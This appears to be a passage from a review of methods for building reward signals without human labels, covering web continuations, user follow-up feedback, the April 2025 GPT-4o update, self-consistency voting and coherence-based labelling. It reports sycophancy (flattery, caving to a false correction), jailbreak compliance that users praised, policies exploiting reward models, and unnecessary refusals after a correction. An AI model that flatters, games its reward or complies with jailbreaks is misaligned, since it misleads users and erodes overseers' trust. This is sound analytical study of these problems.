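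The Llama-based reward model scored 36.2% on RewardBench 2. A reward model of the same size from the Skywork series, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scored 74.7%. Five untrained reward models that differed only in their random starting weights averaged about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 30%. The heuristic's best result, 57.0%, came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model already trained to follow instructions.

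The researchers also used this larger reward model to train policies by reinforcement learning. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. As a control, they repeated this with the same Qwen reward model before it had been trained on any pairs, when its scoring layer still had random weights. The table, from Fan and colleagues' project page, gives the percentage of test problems each policy solved. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

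| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Reward model trained on web pages | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork reward model, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

The web-trained reward model's largest gain is on MATH, where the 3B policy's score rises from 26.8% to 42.0%, but the untrained reward model accounts for 13.1 of those 15.2 points. Its output layer was random, so it could not have distinguished good mathematics from bad. Perhaps the policy learned something simpler, such as finishing within the 512-token limit or stating its answer in a form the checking program could read. Each figure is also the best of five rounds of training, which inflates the results in every row.

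Training on web pages beat the control in all four columns, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, a lead of 0.7 points is about nine problems. The reward model seems to have learned something about mathematics from the pairs, but much less than the comparison with the original policy suggests.

The web pages may be more useful as preparation for training on other pairs. When Fan and colleagues then trained on a mixture of existing preference datasets, the reward model first trained on web pages gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 6.5 for the same base model without that stage. An instruction-trained version of Llama gained 13.1. Anthropic similarly found in 2021 that mined pairs helped as an earlier stage. The mixture Fan and colleagues used included the Stanford pairs from Reddit, so some of what the study calls curated preference data consists of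 votes on forum replies.

### What fits the page

The log-ratio result shows what these pairs reward. If the rejected continuations are a random sample of all continuations, the best score for a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$ is

$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} + C$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ follows this prompt and $p(y)$ is the chance that it follows any prompt. A continuation scores high if it is much more likely after this passage than after others.

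This removes some of the problems with votes and edits. In every batch, each continuation is the chosen text once and the rejected text for every other prompt, and the loss gives the two roles equal weight. Long continuations are therefore exactly as common among the chosen texts as among the rejected ones, as are polite or confident ones. The invariance theorem describes this kind of cancellation. But truth cancels out too, as accuracy did when the rejected captions came from other images, so the loss rewards truth only when it helps a continuation fit the page.

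Suppose a web page argues, wrongly, that 0.999… is slightly less than 1. Suppose also that the sentence "so there is a tiny gap between them" follows such a passage 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for passages in general, and that "In fact, they are the same number" follows it 2% of the time, compared with 0.5% in general. The false sentence scores $\log 80 \approx 4.4$ and the true one $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, so the reward model would give the false sentence a 95% chance of being preferred. The heuristic would treat the false sentence as the correct choice because it is the one that came next on the page.

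The sample documents in the study's appendix show milder cases. In one forum thread, someone asks what Richard Feynman meant by saying that light takes a path where small changes make no first-order difference to the travel time. One commenter replies that Feynman means light takes the quickest path, although the passage quoted in the question is subtler. Another commenter gives the correct reading a few lines later. If a cut fell just before the mistaken reply, the chosen text would begin with it.

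Another page has an exercise about finding the height of a room and gives the answer, 16 feet. The answer is followed by an invitation to report errors and a list of similar exercises. A student who asked an AI model about the room would want to know how to get to 16, but the heuristic treats the list of other exercises as the better continuation. The researchers also joined pages end to end, so some chunks run from one page into the next. In those chunks, the chosen text came next only because of the order of the files.

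Fit can still be a useful guide when the pages are mostly right, since a wrong step fits badly into a correct proof. This may partly explain why the better collection of pages gave larger gains. Fit is a weaker guide when the prompt contains a mistake. A user who writes "since 0.999… is less than 1, how big is the gap?" has written the opening of the misguided page, and an answer that accepts the mistake fits that opening better than one that corrects it. Fan and colleagues did not test for this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

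### Early signals from conversations

In a conversation, unlike on a web page, the person who asked the question can react to the answer. Researchers studied such reactions before ChatGPT-style assistants had produced large public logs. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used conversations between the public and BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot. They treated a reply as good if, for example, the user then wrote a long message or one with positive sentiment. Models trained to predict these signals could then select among candidate replies.

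Human evaluators found the selected replies better overall than the original chatbot's, but the signals had different side effects. Optimising for longer conversations led to more controversial or unfriendly replies, while optimising for positive sentiment reduced them. The researchers had assumed that people keep talking when they enjoy a conversation, which was true often enough to look reasonable. But people also write a lot when something has annoyed them, so optimising for length could lead the chatbot to provoke its users, though nobody had intended that.

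### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from the user's next message on a much larger scale. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Of the neutral messages the researchers read, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the answer.

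To extract the feedback, they had an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sort each follow-up into one of five categories. They discarded the neutral category and gave the answers in the others a grade:

1. explicit rejection ("No, that's not what I need")
2. correction of an error ("I asked for Python, not C++")
3. positive engagement ("Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?")
4. explicit satisfaction ("Thanks, this solves it")

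This produced 186,000 graded answers. They are not preference pairs, because each answer has its own grade and no rival. The reward model estimates the chance that an answer's grade $y$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and adds them up:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If those chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. To make pairs, the developer later has a policy generate several answers, then takes the highest-scoring one as the chosen text and the lowest-scoring as the rejected text.

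An unreported number of the grades in this dataset of user feedback are a language model's opinions. Under its instructions, gpt-oss-120b must rely on strong evidence in the user's message and not assume that people who carry on with a topic are satisfied. But when the message is unclear, it may look at the answer and record positive engagement if the answer seems excellent, or rejection if it seems poor. Peng and colleagues also upgraded 12,310 neutral cases to positive because the user had said something positive about a similar request within two turns. They checked 20 of these cases and found the assumption sound in 90%.

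The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore attractive formatting and length. It scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight established reward models. It also came first on a test of choosing correct answers, with 65.6%. It did less well at predicting which answer people prefer, scoring 62.5% against 64.6% for the best rival. This pattern is surprising for a model that learned from people's reactions, but Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The grades that gpt-oss-120b gave on its own may also have helped.

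As with votes, reward models consistently did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. In policy training, the reward model raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while ArmoRM, the older reward model from the forum comparison, raised it to 60.4. The largest gains were on two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. When the policy trained on answers collected in advance, instead of writing new ones throughout training, the average rose only to 58.6.

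### 572 corrected grades

Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. If these complaints are taken at face value, a reward model learns that refusing is bad. They had gpt-oss-120b look for justified refusals that had drawn complaints, and corrected 572 grades, about one in 325.

Without the correction, a 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred the refusal to a harmful answer in 28.5% of the dangerous cases. With the correction, it did so in 90.4%. But on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, the correction lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrected model preferred an unnecessary refusal in more than a quarter of cases.

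A few hundred grades can have this much influence because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the WildChat answers they sampled. A reward model has only a few examples from which to learn how to value a rare kind of text, and if nearly all of them come with a complaint, the log-ratio is strongly negative. The users' messages don't determine how to set this trade-off. The researchers had to decide that some complaints shouldn't count. Learning from conversations was meant to avoid that sort of judgment, but in this case it was better to make it openly.

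The correction covers only refusals, though users can be wrong about other things. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The user seems to be pointing out an error, so the right answer receives a 2. If the model then apologises and agrees, and the user says thanks, the wrong answer receives a 4. A heuristic that preferred the answer after a complaint to the one before it would turn this exchange into a preference pair that rewards giving in to the user.

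### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues, who also worked with WildChat, are more sceptical. They compared it with LMSYS-chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these requests, they found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate ones. Many of the praised exchanges in the Arena data were jailbreaks, where the user encouraged the model to go further. A developer who simply rewards thanks would reward some of these answers.

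Finding the feedback was also hard. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for it in whole conversations, 61% of the messages the model flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of all the messages that contained feedback. Peng and colleagues used a newer model and report high accuracy on the messages it classed as positive or negative, so this problem may be shrinking.

Training on the marks alone gave inconsistent results. Liu and colleagues rewarded answers that had drawn praise and penalised those that had drawn complaints, using a method that does not need pairs. On WildBench, a benchmark of complex requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the Arena data and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral-7B's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat but barely changed with the Arena data.

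Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers that had drawn complaints, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone, and they trained the smaller models to imitate the new answers. With WildChat data, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on the rewrites that used the complaint, 51.7 after training on those that didn't, and 56.2 when the conversations were selected at random. On a set of short questions, the rewrites that used the complaint worked best. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench already state what they want, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows such requests less closely.

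Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is largely at fault. They made 2,000 faulty answers from 500 good ones by adding four kinds of error to each, one at a time. In one example, deleting the condition from a database command made it erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each faulty answer, with or without a simulated user's message about the problem. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the message and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with the message and 42.7% without it.

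A second, stronger model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For Gemini's revisions, it picked the uninformed version in 38% of cases and the informed one in 27%, and rated the rest as ties. Even when only the informed revision had fixed the error, it picked that revision 55% of the time. In real conversations, the corresponding figure was 34%. A judge that misses the error will tend to choose on other grounds, such as style, so its choices can make useful feedback appear to have no benefit.

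The experiment with planted errors is convincing for correct feedback, because the model that planted each error also wrote the message about it. The evidence from real conversations is weaker. There, a revision counted as "fixed" if a model judged that it addressed the user's complaint, and the model agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing a complaint doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the Canberra example, the revision that changed the capital to Sydney would count as fixed.

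They also asked how much of the feedback should influence the answers that other people get. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. The complaint shows what this user wants, but a reward model trained to score the original recipe lower would learn that pasta should be vegan for everybody. A language model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback as applying to all users with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. So in about half of the cases, a rule that treats a complaint as a sign of a worse answer would turn one person's wish into a general preference, even if the complaint was reasonable.

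The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a message's content can help a model repair the answer that the message refers to. Mined preferences usually record only whether the message was positive or negative, and the results of Liu and colleagues still give reason for caution about using that alone.

### Silence, persistence and leaving

Most follow-ups contain neither thanks nor complaints, so a developer who wants more data may treat silence as approval. Silence is some evidence that an answer was good, but how strong depends on whether the user could have noticed a problem. Suppose one answer in five is wrong both in programming and in history, and that users report 80% of the broken programs but only 5% of the false dates. Among the answers that drew no complaint, about 5% of the programs are still broken, while 19% of the historical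 answers are still wrong. A reward model trained to prefer uncontested answers would learn to penalize the errors that people catch, but would hardly penalize a false date that sounds right.

Persistence is even more ambiguous, and researchers have interpreted it in opposite ways. Pang and colleagues treated long conversations as a sign of success. Liu and colleagues follow a scheme that counts rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback. In the WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, about nine in ten messages after the first contained feedback. Peng and colleagues, whose categories require clear evidence of an attitude, found it in fewer than two in ten messages from the same collection. The samples differ, but much of the gap must come from the definitions.

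A student who reads a proof and asks, "Why is that step allowed?" may have found the proof unclear, or may have understood it well enough to ask a good question. Under one scheme, this is a request for clarification and counts against the answer. Under the other, it is neutral unless the student begins with "Interesting", which makes it positive engagement. The answer's grade depends partly on how expressive the student is. If enthusiastic people tend to ask about certain subjects, or to prefer chattier answers, the reward model will learn to favour those too.

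These datasets omit the last answer in a conversation, because no user message follows it. Some users leave because that answer was what they needed, and others because they have given up. A model that always solved the problem at once would generate few follow-ups and so little training data, while one that needed three attempts might receive two complaints and then thanks for the third answer, which the user would rather have had first.

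### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release, OpenAI says that as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

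OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It does not attribute the whole episode to the ratings, and outsiders can't work out how much the ratings contributed because several things changed at once.

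OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial could not independently check the ratings because both measured whether users were pleased, so a model that had learned to please people at the expense of helping them would look like an improvement.

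Thumbs ratings are only partly comparable to the heuristics in this section. They are explicit, since someone who clicks the button means to rate the answer, whereas someone who types a follow-up usually just wants to continue. A thumbs-down also needs no classifier to identify it as negative. But both signals come from the person who has just received the answer, often before they can know whether it was any good. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may thank the model for its encouragement within a minute, and find out months later whether it was good advice.

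## Self-consistency: treating the model's most common answer as better

A developer can do without votes, edits and follow-up messages from people by asking a model the same question several times and treating its most common answer as the better one. Researchers call agreement among the answers self-consistency. They first used it to pick an answer for the user, by sampling several solutions and returning the most frequent result. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used it to make preference pairs in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*.

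### From repeated answers to a pair

Their method takes a problem without an answer key, sometimes one that the model wrote itself, and goes through five steps:

1. The model writes $k$ solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and counts how many solutions share it. Call this count $V(y)$ for a solution $y$.
3. If the highest count reaches a threshold $\tau$, a solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen text $y_c$, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected text $y_r$. Otherwise the program drops the problem.
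4. The pair receives a weight equal to the gap in votes, $w = (V(y_c) - V(y_r))/k$.
5. The model trains on the weighted pairs, then writes new solutions for another round.

The loss for one pair is

$$L = w\left(L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x)\right)$$

where $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen text in tokens. The second term trains the model to imitate the chosen text, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

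Suppose 9 of 16 solutions end in 42 and the other 7 in 36. The pair's weight is $(9-7)/16 = 0.125$. A split of 15 to 1 would give 0.875, so that pair would count seven times as much. The weight makes a narrow majority count for less, but the method still labels 42 as better than 36.

Prasad and colleagues used Llama 3 models from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Two rounds of training on pairs chosen by vote raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. Pairs made with the correct answers did only slightly better, at 64.3% and 20.3%, while pairs picked by the reward model ArmoRM did worse, at 50.1% and 18.1%. The researchers did use some correct answers, since they chose the threshold and the best version of each model on a held-out set of solved problems.

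The threshold strongly affects the quality of the pairs. The table gives results from the first round on MATH. The accuracy margin is how much more often the chosen answer was correct than the rejected one, in percentage points.

| Votes required for the top answer | Accuracy margin | Pairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 | 1,800 | 17.4% |
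| 70% | 68 | 700 | 14.8% |

How often the model agrees with itself clearly helps predict whether its answer is correct. But a stricter agreement threshold also removes problems the model is unsure about, and at 70% too few pairs remained to train it well.

The most common answer's share of the votes grew with every round on all the benchmarks. Prasad and colleagues suggest three explanations: the model became more accurate, preference training reduces variety in general, and the model learned to give its majority answer the first time. The second round on GSM8K fits the last explanation, because accuracy with a single answer rose from 61.0% to 63.9% even though the majority answer among eight became slightly less accurate, falling from 71.5% to 71.1%.

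### Why agreement might indicate truth

Nobody has judged the most common answer, so the case for calling it better depends on how errors are distributed. Prasad and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions rarely reach the same answer, while correct solutions all do.

They checked this with Somers' D, a measure of how well one ranking predicts another, where 1 is perfect. Somers' D between vote counts and correctness was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a whole table of names and attributes. Votes were most informative on ZebraLogic, even though the model found it hard. One likely reason is that such a table can be filled in wrongly in so many ways that two wrong solutions rarely match.

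Voting can do worse than asking once on yes-or-no questions, because every wrong answer is the same. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its errors are spread over twenty different numbers at 3% each, the correct number easily gets the most votes. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a majority vote among 15 answers is correct only 21% of the time.

The premise also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in 11 of 16 answers, and Canberra in the other 5, produces a pair with a weight of 0.375 in favour of Sydney. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. An answer key would be most useful on those problems.

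Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily help. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues note in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) that a correct answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. They trained a small ranking program to choose among the answers using five features, including how common an answer is and how similar the reasoning is across the solutions that reach it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and things, the program did better with 18 answers than a plain vote did with 99, but it needed correct answers to learn from. If a correct answer is the rarest in the sample, the self-consistency heuristic makes it the rejected text.

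### A 55 to 45 split

Some questions, unlike math problems, have no single correct answer. Suppose a developer includes questions about family life, such as whether parents may read their 15-year-old's private messages. Both views are defensible, and the model's answers are "no" 55% of the time and "yes" 45%.

With 16 answers to each such question, "no" leads in 56% of cases, "yes" leads in 26%, and the rest are ties with a weight of zero. About 69% of the usable pairs therefore favour "no". Clear wins count for more than narrow ones, which raises the share of the total weight favouring "no" to 74%. With 100 answers per question, about 86% of the pairs favour "no", and with enough answers nearly all of them would, even though the model gives that answer only slightly more often than "yes".

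The effect on the trained model can be larger still. If each view is a single text and $\beta$ is 0.5, the value Prasad and colleagues used, then with 16 answers per question the preference part of the loss is lowest when the model answers "no" about 90% of the time. The imitation part alone would lead the model to answer "no" 74% of the time. Either way, the next round of voting starts from a larger majority.

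The heuristic can penalise a qualified answer more than a minority view. If 8 answers say "no", 6 say "yes" and 2 say that it depends on whether the child is in danger, the qualified answer is the rarest and becomes the rejected text. The pair has a weight of 0.375, three times that of a 9 to 7 split. If a model usually qualified its answers, the heuristic would instead penalise it for taking a position. In both cases, training removes variety that is useful to users. Over many conversations, they could infer that a question is open if the model's answers split 55 to 45, or that it is nearly settled if they split 90 to 10.

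These percentages are calculated from an invented split. Prasad and colleagues measured the majority's growth only on mathematics and logic, where some of it reflected better answers. They propose extending the method to tasks such as summarising, where two outputs rarely match exactly, but did not test it there. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) gives theoretical support for the general effect. It analysed rewards that a model derives from its own outputs and concluded that they all sharpen the answers the model already favours, "amplifying existing preferences rather than discovering new knowledge". How strongly this affects moral or political answers is still debated. Which view it would favour is also debated, since a model's initial lean comes largely from pretraining.

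### Training directly on the vote

Since 2025, researchers have mostly skipped the preference pairs and used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. A paid rater assigning these rewards would be given the same instruction as before.

The gains can be large. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which this training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 66.4% to 85.2% accuracy on 500 MATH problems when it voted over 64 answers. The gains often don't carry over to other models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and only the mathematics-specialised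 models improved. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got better at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

Rewarding self-consistency encourages collapse because a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whatever that answer is. For a single question, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) extends the argument to many questions. The model uses the same weights for all of them, so it can drift towards giving the same answer to everything. The paper's remedy is to train the model only on the reasoning that leads to the final answer, not on the words of the answer itself. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that a model could also fill the answer box with some frequent symbol.

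A common training method makes this worse by rescaling the rewards within each group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $v$ of the answers agrees with the majority, the rescaled rewards are

$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{minority}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

With 9 answers against 7, each majority answer gets 0.88 and each minority answer gets −1.13. With 15 against 1, each majority answer gets 0.26 and the lone dissenting answer gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* observes that the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as the majority grows. The model therefore receives its strongest correction against the dissenting answer, even if that answer is correct.

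Rahman and colleagues also trained models on corrupted answer keys, replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the key corrupted, although some of them had failed when trained on votes. Voting may be more fragile because the vote changes as the model does, so the model can bring the vote into agreement with its own answers, which it can't do with a fixed key.

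The researchers got the weakest model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, to learn from votes by first training it on worked reasoning. It learned more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, but training it on finished solutions alone did not help. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, as judged by another language model. Other safeguards monitor the vote itself. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. It adds that such methods reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

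### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues asked why training on votes works when the majority is so often wrong. Each training step combines the corrections from a batch of questions into one change to the model. A question's own correction accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer, so one wrong label matters little, but wrong labels do harm when they push in the same direction.

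Random errors only weaken the signal, as in the earlier example of jokes. Let $r$ be an answer's correct reward, 0 or 1, and suppose each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the correct reward multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the model still learns in the right direction, at 60% of the normal strength.

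To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared how each kind of reward would change a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with how correct rewards would change it. A cosine of 1 between the two changes means they point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they conflict. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with correct training |
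|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. Random flips did not harm the direction of training, but the same number of flips under the length rule nearly ruined it. This is good experimental support for distinguishing random from systematic errors, a distinction that applies to all these heuristics.

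In mathematics, the errors of majority votes were about as scattered as random ones. Rewarding majority answers and rewarding correct answers moved the model in matching directions at each step, but the results differed. After 20 steps on a 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward and to 84.5% with correct answers. The accuracy of single answers improved almost as much with votes (23.7 points) as with correct answers (26.2 points). As in the earlier preference training, the model trained on votes mostly learned to give its majority answer the first time.

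Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst when the same misconception affects many questions. The same reasoning applies to values, although they did not test this. Arithmetic errors on different problems are mostly unrelated, so they would cancel out in a larger batch. A leaning towards parental authority or one political party would remain, because it would push the answers to many questions in the same direction.

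### Coherence across questions

Agreement need not be limited to one question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and marks each one true or false. It gives a set of labels $D$ the score

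$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$ given the others. The second part, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts.

Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the program starts by labelling eight claims at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it recover from poor initial labels. The equivalent instruction to a paid rater would be "Give marks that are easy to predict from your other marks."

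Llama models trained on these labels reached 77.0% when judging solutions to GSM8K problems and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Training on correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, a set of paired answers that people had compared, the method scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for training on human labels. The Alpaca test measured agreement with the majority of four people, while each human training label came from one person, so some of the lead may reflect noise in individual judgments.

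Wen and colleagues then labelled 5,000 pairs with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. On average this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, whose standard may differ from what users want.

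In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and labelled that one better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The method can bring out a standard the model already has, but it can't discover a developer's unstated preference. A community with unusual tastes would get the model's idea of a good poem, not the community's.

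Wen and colleagues also compared the method's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The method's labels worked much better. The researchers suspect that these labels match the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, the remaining errors also follow that understanding, and an accuracy score doesn't show the direction of their bias.

### Marking each step of a solution

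Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a similar idea to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. They place a plus sign after each step before a suspected mistake and a minus sign after the mistake, then measure the probability a language model assigns to these signs. They score several solutions together, so earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. They train a separate reward model to place the signs where the joint score is high.

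On four sets of problems, this reward model was better at finding the first mistake in a solution than the same language model judging each solution alone. On the hardest set, its F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, rose from 26.6 to 39.8. When it picked the best of eight solutions, it averaged 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine reward models trained with human labels or correct answers.

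The unsupervised version also held up better as a reward. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a matching reward model on human step labels, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model learned to exploit it within 50 rounds. The same model completed its training with the unsupervised version without any sign of exploiting it. A general model of the same size eventually exploited both. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Both reward models stayed fixed during training, so the absence of a vote that shifts as the model learns can't be the whole reason. The results are encouraging for mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or not, but they are weak evidence about essays or advice, where a "mistake" may be a departure from the scoring model's taste.

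### The arbitrary-features objection

A basic weakness of coherence is that labels can be logically consistent and still favour bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues give a small example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that the two claims in each pair get opposite labels. Four sets of labels satisfy this, including one that marks both lying and cheating as more harmless.

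Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a general version of this point. They examined contrast-consistent search, which searches a model's internal activity for a feature that behaves like truth. The method favours confident values and expects a statement with probability $p$ to have a negation with probability $1-p$. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, can meet both criteria perfectly without having anything to do with truth. If the property holds, the statement is assigned 1 and its negation 0, and if it doesn't, the values are reversed. In their experiments, such methods often found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity instead of what the model knew.

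Wen and colleagues accept the objection to logical consistency and reply that mutual predictability solves the problem. Their method scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 68.0% on Alpaca, compared with 63.0% and 53.0% for contrast-consistent search. This shows that adding mutual predictability often selects the intended concept on standard benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee that result, because a political slant can also make labels easy to predict from one another.

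*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence and a preliminary experiment. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had to tell honest solutions by GPT-5 from deceptive ones. The deceptive solutions fooled it when it judged them directly. The researchers instead measured how much more probable the solutions on a topic became when the model read them together, and the honest ones scored higher. This may be because a lie is hard to keep consistent with everything around it. A sincere mistake that runs through all the solutions would not create that inconsistency.

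*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on values. One of its tests used LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements. The prompt was about whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The one exception combined several simple readings of the model's internal activity. In another test, the prompt was about which online comments were sexually explicit, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Both prompts were clear, so a developer who read only the prompt would have thought that the labels were about facts or explicitness. Wen and colleagues still want people to check whether a model has interpreted a written principle as intended.

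## How the encoded values reach a trained model

A preference for jokes in a reward model affects users only when a developer trains a policy on the reward model's scores or uses them to choose among the policy's answers. Both methods favor high-scoring text, so a property that raises the score only slightly can become much more common in the policy's answers than in the chosen texts.

### How training amplifies a small reward

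A policy that pursued the score without any limit might end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\eta$ is the size of the penalty, training tries to maximise

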